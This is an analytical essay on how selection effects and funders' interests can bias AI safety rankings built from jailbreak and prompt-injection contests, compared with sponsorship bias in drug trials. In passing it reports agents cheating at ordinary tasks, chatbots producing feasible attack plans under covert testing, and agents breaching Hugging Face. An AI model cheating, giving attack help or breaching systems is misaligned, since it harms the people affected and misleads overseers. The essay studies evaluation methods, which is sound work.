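# Selection effects and conflicts of interest in comparative safety rankings of AI models

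## What a safety ranking measures and where bias can enter

A safety ranking is a published ordering of AI models by how well they resist attempts to make them behave harmfully. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, published a recent example based on a public contest in which people try to break them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched contest platform offers $300,000 in prizes. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 and sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names the company hid from them. Among the 24 models in the resulting table, attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

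Does it follow that GPT-6.1 Terra is safer than Nemotron? The gap is nearly fortyfold, and the conclusion may well be right. But "model A is safer than model B" is a claim about how the two would fare outside the contest, and it needs more than the two percentages. The contestants must have pressed both models about equally hard, with attacks like the ones the reader worries about. Both models must have run with the protections that real users would meet. Whoever or whatever decided that a model had broken must have been as strict with one as with the other. And the table must not be a lucky pick from a drawer of other tables. (On that last point Gray Swan states that it publishes every result.)

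In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to give help that its developer wants it to refuse. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user puts hostile instructions in material that the agent reads during a task. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) gives documents, tickets and web pages as typical hiding places. The attack set is the collection of attacks that the evaluator uses, and the judge is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its safeguards and the developer's own tests. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not develop.

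The score is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes. The choice of unit matters because twenty wordings of one forbidden request count as twenty attacks but only one goal. In the November contest, there were 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, a rate of 2.8%, while 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants, or 26%, managed at least one break. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a headline has room for only one.

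Many kinds of organization publish safety rankings. Some, like Gray Swan, are testing companies. Others, like the network company F5, sell security products (*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, 2026). The nonprofit FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them, and warned that a good result "is not a certificate of safety". *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 models for Stanford University. Governments also test models, but do not always name them.

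### From the threat to the published table

Every ranking depends on a series of choices that begins before anyone writes an attack. The evaluator first has to decide who the imagined attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends building tests around specific pathways to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced person, for instance, the prompts should read as if such a person wrote them.

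The threat being tested affects both a model's score and its rank. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), at the network company Cisco, attacked models with single messages and over longer conversations, and the paired results ranked the models differently from either kind of attack alone. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, on Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in a test of whether agents cheat at ordinary tasks, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. An evaluator who chooses one of those tests as the headline result also chooses, perhaps without thinking about it, which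 developer looks good.

Bias can also enter through the attacks used to test each model. In July 2026, 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, a live table that scores models against exploits that researchers have validated, listed the same attack success rate, 36%, for GPT-5.6 (617 of 1,697 probes) and GPT-5.4 (492 of 1,385). If all the probes used on GPT-5.4 were also used on GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 faced 312 additional probes. Its attack success rate on the shared probes would be 22% if all 312 succeeded and 45% if none did. Either model could therefore be clearly the weaker one, even though the table shows a tie.

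The evaluator must then decide what counts as "the model". Artificial Analysis, a company, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that it tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This is reasonable for the stated aim of simulating how a motivated attacker would reach each model, since a person who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But a hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters needs a different comparison, because the index compares open-weight models without filters to proprietary services with them.

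The judge labels the models' answers as successes or failures, and the evaluator combines these labels into a score. The score depends on the attempt budget, k, which is the number of tries an attacker gets before the attack counts as failed. If each independent try has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attack success rate is 1% at k = 1 and about 95% at k = 300.

The last step in producing a ranking is publishing the results. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and each produced a feasible attack plan. As the news site Bot Mutiny reported in *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the office labelled the results Platform A to D, and its summary does not match letters to names, so the models cannot be ranked from it. Names would not have helped much, because the office had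 randomly given two platforms a scenario about explosives and the other two one about the electrical grid.

Developers also choose what to publish. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that the results developers reported came from a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. When each developer picks its own tests, a reader cannot compare two system cards row by row.

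### The observed rate and the quantity behind it

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Microsoft, examines when two attack success rates support a comparison. It separates the number an evaluator observes from the quantity that number is meant to represent. Suppose attacks succeed 65% of the time in one arm of a test and 40% in the other. The difference describes the attacks that were run, but calling one model more vulnerable also requires an inference about attacks that nobody ran and a judgement about what safety consists of.

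In statistical language the observed ASR is an estimate, and the thing it estimates is an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call the estimand the attack success probability and write it α. Three specifications fix its meaning:

- a criterion for what counts as an undesirable answer;
- a distribution of harmful goals, meaning the range of things attackers want and how often they want each;
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

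The criterion here is whether an expert would rule that the answer violates the stated policy. The judge only approximates that ruling, often poorly. A precise criterion can still have nothing to do with safety. For example, an evaluator could define an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

On this view, a comparison of success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands and that a difference between them bears on the claim. The second is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate accurately measures its estimand.

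The argument for the coherence condition uses an analogy with medicine. In a trial that follows patients for three years, 65% survive on the new treatment and 40% on the standard one. This is some evidence that the new treatment is better, though side effects also matter. If the researchers instead counted survivors after two years on the new treatment and three years on the standard one, the comparison would be unfair, because patients on the new treatment would have had a year less in which to die. Adding more patients or getting a smaller p-value would not fix this.

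Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies quite often make the kind of mismatched comparison that they say no reasonable medical study would make. One published comparison counted one attack method as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, but allowed the rival method only one response. The mismatch can be even larger between rankings. The Artificial Analysis index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model can raise its score by becoming more helpful. FAR.AI's scores are in dollars. A model can rank high on one list and low on the other without contradiction, because the lists estimate different things.

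Measurements can be invalid even when the estimands match. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the 160 "harmful" requests in a well-known jailbreak study and found that many were harmless, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model that answers requests like these sensibly gets a lower safety score.

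The judge's errors can similarly bias the comparison. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each actually fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Their expected measured failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge errs towards leniency on the first system and severity on the second.

That example gives a usable definition. A ranking is biased between two models if they are equally robust against the stated threat and their expected scores differ, where "expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same procedure. Write S for a model's observed score, b for the amount by which the procedure overstates or understates α on average, and e for luck. Then for models A and B:

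S_A − S_B = (α_A − α_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If two models are equally robust, the first bracket is zero and luck averages out, so the expected gap is b_A − b_B. An error that affects both models by the same amount cancels, so a test that makes every model look alarmingly unsafe may still rank them correctly.

### Random error, selection effects and conflicts of interest

Random error, the e in the formula, shrinks with more testing but can be large. In Gray Swan's test of cheating agents, which uses 25 scenarios, Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The model's exact place among the leaders is therefore partly due to chance.

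Sampling error matters less in the November contest. If the contestants spread their 5.7 million messages about evenly, each model received more than 200,000, and simple sampling error on Nemotron's 11.4% is little more than a tenth of a percentage point either way. The true margin is wider, since messages from one person resemble each other. Even so, b is a better reason than sampling error to doubt the gap between Nemotron and GPT-6.1 Terra, and collecting more messages would not reduce b.

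A selection effect is one source of b. It occurs when what the evaluator tested or reported is not representative of what the ranking claims to describe, and it can arise without bad faith. Suppose models A and B are equally robust. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 100 work on A and 100 work on B, but only 10 work on both because the models have different weak spots. An engineer who happens to get access to A first tries every attack on it, reasonably discards the 900 that fail, and runs the remaining 100 on both models. All 100 work on A, but only 10 work on B. With 10,000 candidates in the same proportions, the final test would have 1,000 attacks and the scores would still be 100% and 10%, with a narrower margin of error.

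Gray Swan draws the attacks for its benchmarks from its contests, so the results may depend on which models those attacks had already beaten. Comparisons by public bodies can be skewed too. The AI Security Institute's list of open questions includes how much effort to spend drawing out each model's abilities when time is short, and how unequal effort affects comparisons between systems.

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could influence an evaluator's choices, whether or not it does. The security firm PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as having "leading ASR on frontier models from every provider". A firm that sells itself this way gains from attacks that work. If it searches equally hard for attacks on every model, all the scores rise and the ranking may stay the same. But PromptArmor also promotes its benchmark as the only known one with any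 success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and a firm that wants to make that claim has a motive to search longest for attacks on whichever model has resisted them, which could change the ranking.

The stake and the distortion can each occur without the other. The engineer in the example had no stake and produced a badly skewed test. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and pays for its public ones itself, according to Faisal. The sales are by definition a conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that the contest figures are wrong. Such a stake is worth knowing about because there are many defensible options at each link of the chain. An evaluator can choose the most convenient threat, attacks, settings and judge without ever making a choice that a critic could call an error. How often that happens is an empirical question, and medical researchers have had longer to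 study it.

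## What funding does to head-to-head drug trials

A head-to-head trial is a clinical trial that compares two or more active treatments with each other, so it is the closest equivalent in medicine to a safety ranking. The company that makes one of the treatments often pays for the trial, and a competitor may pay for another trial of the same two. If the source of funding made no difference, the trials should usually favor the same treatment.

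Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared the newer schizophrenia drugs with each other, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. They took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The sponsor's drug was favoured in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), and in 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed. When different manufacturers had paid for trials of the same two drugs, the conclusions often contradicted each other, so a ranking built from these abstracts would be circular, as the title suggests.

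Two members of the team then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for choices that could have tilted the results, such as the dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses bring more side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses, sometimes up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg its most effective dose.

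Entry criteria could also bias a trial. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when the later drugs arrived, and some patients had already failed to respond to it. Reports seldom stated whether a trial excluded these patients. A trial that included them tested risperidone partly on people for whom it was known not to work.

The remaining suspicions concerned statistics and wording. Two trials would count a drug as "no worse than the rival" if it had just over 60% of the rival's effect. One research group corrected for multiple statistical tests in one study but not in a comparable one. Many reports described in detail the results that favoured the sponsor's drug, but covered unfavourable results in a short sentence at the end or left them out.

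Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. Nobody reran a trial with the suspect choice removed, and most of the choices were subtle. The team did not think sponsors had set out to mislead anyone, and found that company trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which were very small. Some of the contradictions also have an innocent explanation. A company whose drug causes little weight gain can pay for a trial of weight gain and win fairly, while its competitor wins fairly on another outcome.

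### Statins and the wider record

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, asked a similar question about statins, which lower cholesterol. They coded 192 published trials that compared a statin with another drug. Where both drugs were statins, they called the newer one the test drug. Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker had funded the trial, after adjustment for factors such as blinding and sample size. The odds that the trial's authors drew a conclusion favouring the test drug were about 35 times as high.

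An odds ratio multiplies odds rather than probabilities, so a ratio of 20 would raise a 20% chance of a favourable result to 83%. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, from 4.4 to 93 for results and from 7.1 to 168 for conclusions, so the data support a large association but leave its size highly uncertain.

Across all 192 trials, by contrast, Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between industry-funded trials and the rest. A plausible reason is that "industry" includes both the test drug's maker and its competitors, which have opposing interests. Readers who know only that a company funded a trial, and not which company, can tell little about which drug the trial might favor.

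Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, argued that sponsors did not distort the measurements in statin trials. They combined 183 trials in a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share to estimate the effect of each drug at each dose. After they accounted for drug and dose, the fall in LDL cholesterol differed by an average of only 1.8 mg/dL between industry-sponsored trials and others, with a 95% interval from 11.1 mg/dL in one direction to 7.7 in the other. They concluded that real differences between statins at different doses explained the earlier discrepancies.

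Both findings can be right, because Bero and colleagues counted which drugs won, while Naci and colleagues measured how much each dose lowered cholesterol. A company that tests a strong dose of its own statin against a weak dose of a competitor's can win even if every measurement is accurate. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials in which almost all the comparisons used non-equivalent doses. An audit of the laboratory work would not detect this bias, because it comes from the choice of doses.

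The broadest summary of the medical evidence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of the other studies had favourable results, 76% of the sponsored ones would. Favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored studies (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

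Reviewers usually look for bias with a standard checklist, which covers whether a trial randomised its patients properly, concealed the next allocation from staff, followed patients up, reported all the outcomes it should have, and kept people from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). Cochrane found that sponsored studies did better than other studies on blinding and no differently on the other four points. The checklist therefore does not explain why sponsored studies have more favourable results. Cochrane did find that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

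These ratios are hard to interpret because sponsored and unsponsored studies may test different products. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials and found that 364 of the 409 with industry funding (89%) favoured a sponsored treatment, almost the same share as in the schizophrenia abstracts. But companies have good reason to fund drugs that work, and doctors have good reason to cite trials of them. About a fifth of the 600 trials also had no comparison group.

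Comparisons of similar trials give a smaller and less certain effect. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Their measure falls below 1 if commercially funded trials exaggerate a treatment's effect. It was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they could not rule out that funding makes no difference. The studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), while those that looked only at funding gave 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), so perhaps a funder's control over the work matters more than its money. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project that produced a preliminary figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about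 a fifth of its data.

### The same drugs under different funders

The best test of funding's effect would keep the drugs the same and change only the funder. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) comes close by using cases in which different funders tested the same pair of drugs.

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993. Over the next decade and a half, it paid for trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-selling antidepressant. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three that had other funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials that compared the same two molecules on the same standard outcomes.

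This contrast is weak evidence by itself. If funding had no influence and Effexor's 13 wins fell at random among the 17 trials, the three trials with other funding would contain at most one win about 12% of the time. Oostrom uses the pair as an illustration, and the method depends on repeating the comparison across many pairs.

It also accounts for the size of each win. For antidepressants, the outcome is the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half, measured as close to eight weeks as possible. Oostrom's *Online Appendix* gives these shares for a smaller set of trials that tested only Effexor and Prozac. In the seven trials sponsored by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, 68.7% of patients responded to Effexor and 61.3% to Prozac, a lead of 7.4 percentage points. In the one trial that neither drug's maker sponsored, the shares were 70.4% and 70.7%, so Effexor was 0.3 points behind.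 Relative to Prozac, Effexor therefore did 7.7 points better in the trials Wyeth sponsored.

Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences. Subtracting Prozac's response rate from Effexor's in each group of trials removes anything that affects both drugs equally, such as patients who would have recovered anyway. Subtracting one difference from the other then removes any real advantage Effexor has, which should appear whoever funds the trial. Apart from chance, the remainder is the sponsorship effect, the difference in a product's measured performance between studies its maker funded and otherwise similar studies its maker did not fund.

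Oostrom estimates the average of this effect over 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, which contain 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). In slightly simplified notation, the equation for arm i of trial j is:

y_ij = α + β·Sponsor_ij + G_dp + γ·X_ij + ε_ij

Here y is the drug's efficacy relative to the placebo or, if there is none, to the least effective arm. Sponsor equals 1 if the drug's maker or marketer had a stake in the trial and 0 otherwise, and β is the sponsorship effect. G is a separate baseline for each drug d in each pair p, so Effexor's results against Prozac are compared only with its results against Prozac in other trials. X holds the publication period and the type of rating scale, and ε is the remaining error.

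Antidepressant and antipsychotic trials use different scales, so Oostrom expresses efficacy in standard deviations. Sponsorship is associated with a gain of 0.17 standard deviations (the estimate of β), which is 49% of the average relative efficacy of 0.35. The average chance of a drug being the most effective in its trial is 39%, and sponsorship is associated with a 28 percentage point increase in that chance.

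The pairing matters because Oostrom also finds that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials would count both habits as part of the sponsorship effect. Comparing within pairs removes them, but it still assumes that trials with different funders are otherwise equivalent. They are not quite, because within a pair the sponsored trials took place about four years earlier. A new drug may win approval partly through lucky early results and then look worse in later trials, whoever pays for them. The effect falls to 0.14 when Oostrom adjusts for the time since approval, and to 0.10 when larger trials count for more. Both estimates remain statistically significant.

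The estimates for different groups of trials vary more widely. The 95% intervals below follow from the standard errors that Oostrom reports.

| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Average relative efficacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Drug against placebo | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Drug against drug | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.24 | 0.25 |
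| Antidepressants | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Antipsychotics | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Pairs with at least one trial without industry funding | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Pairs with industry-funded trials only | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.30 |

If funders favour their own products, the effect should be largest when rival companies fund the trials, because each has a reason to favour its own product. The estimate relative to its average is largest for pairs with only industry-funded trials, at 83%, compared with 39% for pairs where some trials had no industry funding. But the two intervals overlap almost completely, so the data are consistent with the prediction but don't confirm it.

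The antipsychotic estimate is not statistically significant, even though the circle of contradictory abstracts concerned these drugs. This does not rule out a sponsorship effect, because the estimate is positive and statistically indistinguishable from the antidepressant one. The two studies also measured different things. Heres and colleagues recorded which drug an abstract favoured, while Oostrom compared changes in symptom scores. Selective wording could produce lopsided abstracts even if the scores hardly differed.

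### Trial design and missing trials

A sponsor could influence the result before a trial, through its design, or afterwards, by deciding whether to publish it. Oostrom first tests the role of design with seven recorded characteristics: the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, and the patients' initial severity, dropout rate, age and sex. Oostrom uses these to predict how well each drug should do in each trial, then checks whether they predict better results for sponsored drugs.

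The recorded trial characteristics account for about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the interval around that estimate runs from −38% to 45%. These characteristics could therefore explain nearly half of the effect, or they could have worked against the sponsors. The data also omit some things that a sponsor can choose, such as patients' other illnesses and how closely staff monitored them. The 4% estimate therefore doesn't show that the design choices Heres and colleagues suspected are harmless.

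Publication bias occurs when favourable results are more likely to be published. Oostrom tests for it using 77 unpublished trials whose results were available. An extra standard deviation of relative efficacy is associated with a 15-point rise in the probability of publication among sponsored arms, and a 3-point rise, not distinguishable from zero, among unsponsored arms. Adding the 77 trials to the published ones reduces the sponsorship effect by about 20%.

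Many other trials are probably missing from the data. Oostrom estimates how many from 163 antidepressant trials publicly registered between 2006 and 2010, of which only 23%, or roughly one in four, had results in the data. If each of the 77 unpublished trials in the data represents four that were conducted, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the data, published or not, represents four, and copies of the 77 unpublished trials fill all the gaps, the effect falls by about 90%. This second calculation counts each unpublished trial 19 times.

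The range of 50 to 90% therefore depends on what the missing trials would show. Oostrom assumes that they resemble the known unpublished ones, that the register lists every trial conducted after 2005, and that the data include every registered trial that will ever be published. The first assumption carries most of the weight. Trials that came to light through a regulator or a company website may differ from those that never came to light, and some registered trials may have stopped before they had any results to hide. Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, with large standard errors. The evidence that publication bias contributes is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. (The sponsorship effect is also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration, but other rules and habits changed around the same time.)

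Missing trials would also help explain why the checklist in the Cochrane review failed to account for the gap, because reviewers can only inspect trials that are available. If two drugs are equally good and each trial is as likely to favour one as the other, a company that runs four trials has a 15 in 16 chance (94%) of getting at least one win, which it can publish while withholding the rest. Its competitor can do the same and publish the opposite result just as often. Even if every published trial is flawless, together they are worthless as evidence about which drug is better.

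### How far the analogy with AI reaches

None of these studies tested an AI model, so they cannot establish that safety rankings favour the people who pay for them, and there is no way to convert 0.17 standard deviations on a depression scale into an attack success rate. They do establish that the maker's involvement can be associated with better results for its product even in randomised, double-blind trials with standard outcomes, and that careful work within each trial does not rule this out. An evaluator therefore cannot answer a question about selective reporting by describing how carefully the team ran each test.

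Some ways of tilting a drug trial have close counterparts in AI testing. Giving a competitor's drug at a poor dose is like testing a competitor's model with its usual protections switched off. Enrolling patients who have already failed on the older drug is like attacking a model with jailbreaks chosen because they had already worked on it. Oostrom points out that psychiatric trials rely on an observer's rating, which leaves more room for influence than a laboratory test does. An attack success rate that depends on a judge's reading of an answer is more like an observer's rating than a laboratory test.

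Wyeth could choose the patients and the dose, but Effexor was the same molecule in every trial. An AI developer that knows the attack set can train its model to resist those attacks, and the improvement may not carry over to others. If it does not, the model will rise in the ranking while remaining about as easy to break by other means. This can happen even when the evaluator is impartial, especially if one developer sees the attacks before the rest. Training against the test does not always distort the ranking, since a developer that fixes a weakness real attackers use has made its model safer. But the medical studies cannot be used to estimate how often high scores come from fixes that work only on the test. Changes to models would also complicate applying Oostrom's design to AI, because two tests of "the same" model may involve different versions.

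Cost is another important difference. Oostrom cites an average of $35 million for a late-stage clinical trial, so discarding one is expensive even if the company dislikes the result. Rerunning a set of stored attacks may cost little more than the computing time and the judge's work. In the coin-toss example, a company with ten trials to choose from would have at least one favourable result 1,023 times out of 1,024.

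That arithmetic would exaggerate the danger if an evaluator just repeated the same large AI test. The average arm in Oostrom's data had 100 patients, few enough for results to differ quite a lot between trials by luck. Luck matters much less with many thousands of independent attacks, so the evaluator would usually have to change the attacks, the settings or the judge to get a different winner. A published ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how many other versions of the test the evaluator tried.

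Easy testing can also help critics. Repeating a drug trial takes new patients and often years of work, while an outsider with access to the same attacks and model version could repeat a safety comparison much sooner. Whether easy testing increases or reduces bias depends on how much the evaluator discloses, and the drug studies cannot show which happens in AI.

Omitted results would also be harder to detect in AI evaluations than in drug trials. Oostrom could study unpublished trials because earlier researchers had searched trial registers and regulators' websites, used freedom-of-information requests and asked drug companies for data. A drug regulator may hold trials that no journal has printed, since manufacturers submit trial reports when they seek approval. An abandoned comparison of AI models may leave no record outside the evaluator's own files. In that case, selective publication could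 be as common as in medicine or much rarer, and outsiders, with no equivalent of the 77 trials, could not tell which.

The analogy is probably closest when a developer compares its own model with its competitors' and decides whether to publish the result. It is weaker for a security company that sells testing or protection and has no model in the ranking. The drug studies mostly concern funders with a product in the trial, so readers can predict which result each funder would prefer. To predict what a security company would prefer, they would first have to know who its customers are and what it hopes to sell them.

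## Who pays for, takes part in and gains from AI safety rankings

Asking what an evaluator would gain or lose if each ranked developer moved up or down helps predict which result the evaluator might prefer. A contract with only one developer is more worrying than similar contracts with all of them, which may not affect the ranking order.

### An inventory of interests

An evaluator knows that a developer that pays for one test may pay for another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that missed the top rating at one agency would go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. Unlike a rating agency, which could give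 every bank the top rating, an evaluator cannot rank every customer first. Payment is therefore most likely to distort a ranking when only some of the developers are customers, or when one contract is much larger than the rest.

A donor can also link an evaluator financially to a developer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to that nonprofit, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the same foundation funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and he tied this forecast to stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI. If that happens, some evaluators will depend on donors whose wealth depends on the companies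 being tested. A list of direct payments would not show this interest, though it is remote and there is no evidence that it has changed a result.

Access to models can matter as much as money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish a philanthropic grant, which they treat as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, from a developer's free credits, which the developer can withdraw. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, data or model access, never had more than partial independence. The definitions partly guarantee this result, since independence here includes being able to continue without a provider's consent. Evaluators who worry about losing access have more reason to be lenient with proprietary models than with open-weight ones,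 because the maker of a proprietary model can close their account, while the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

Staff ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid because the field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified people overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies being tested. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for one later.

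Companies that sell security products, such as F5, gain when models look unsafe. They may gain most when the model with the most business users ranks badly, because those users are potential customers. The conflict of interest is more awkward when a company sells attack data to the developers it ranks, because the ranking also advertises the data. A developer near the bottom has a reason to buy the data, and training on them may raise its rank in the next edition.

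For each of these interests, and for the national interests discussed below, a reader can record which ranked developers it affects, whether it favors or disadvantages them, and whether the evaluator disclosed it. A blank entry for one developer can be informative if its competitors' entries are filled in.

### Funding behind the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 public system cards that developers wrote for the most advanced models. It traced every evaluation cited in them to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% (about 353) were internal. The other 166 or so came from outside, a little over two per system card.

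The same outside evaluators assess models from several developers, and some receive funding from developers they help evaluate. Their money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce, although chance would produce some overlap in such a small field.

These figures are based on the number of evaluations the cards cite, so a quick test counts as much as a long investigation. They also depend on what evaluators and funders disclose, so secret contracts would make outside evaluation look more independent than it is. The phrase "in some cases" doesn't give a rate, so it doesn't support the conclusion that developers fund most of their outside evaluators.

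The study also relies on system cards, which developers write, so it maps the testing they chose to cite and may miss rankings published without any developer's involvement. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can boost particular findings by choosing who gets access and what to feature.

The map also doesn't show whether funded evaluators report more favorable results. To find out, researchers would need a comparison like Oostrom's, which compared results for the same pairs of drugs under different funders. The map could help them find suitable pairs if the evaluators had tested the same model versions in the same way.

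### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan hosted the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK AI Security Institute and a group of "frontier labs" (developers of the most advanced models) sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models from nine developers. Of the paper's 31 authors, nine work for Gray Swan, five for government institutes in the UK and US, and 17 for developers whose models appear in the ranking.

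| Developer | Authors of the paper | Part in the contest, as the paper describes it |
|---|---:|---|
| Meta | 11 | Helped develop scenarios and environments; advised on hosting its own model; commented on the paper |
| Anthropic | 3 | Proposed the contest; collaborated on scenarios; made suggestions on design and writing |
| OpenAI | 3 | Collaborated on scenarios; commented on the paper |
| Amazon | 0 | Collaborated on scenarios |
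| Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | 0 | None stated |

The table combines two accounts from the paper that do not quite match. The description of the design lists OpenAI and Amazon among the collaborators on scenarios, but the statement of contributions credits OpenAI only with feedback on the paper and does not mention Amazon. The difference matters for working out which developers saw the scenarios before the contest began.

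Proposing the contest could have helped Anthropic even if everything afterwards was fair. A developer that knows its models resist indirect prompt injection unusually well has a reason to propose a contest on it, much as the maker of a drug that causes little weight gain has a reason to fund a trial that measures weight gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate. But indirect prompt injection is a serious threat, and a developer could equally propose a contest because it is worried about its own models.

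Sponsorship could also help sponsors indirectly. Gray Swan plans to repeat the contest and presumably wants its sponsors back, which gives it a reason to avoid design choices they would dislike. Dziemian and colleagues do not break down the money by sponsor, so readers cannot tell whether losing one company would matter.

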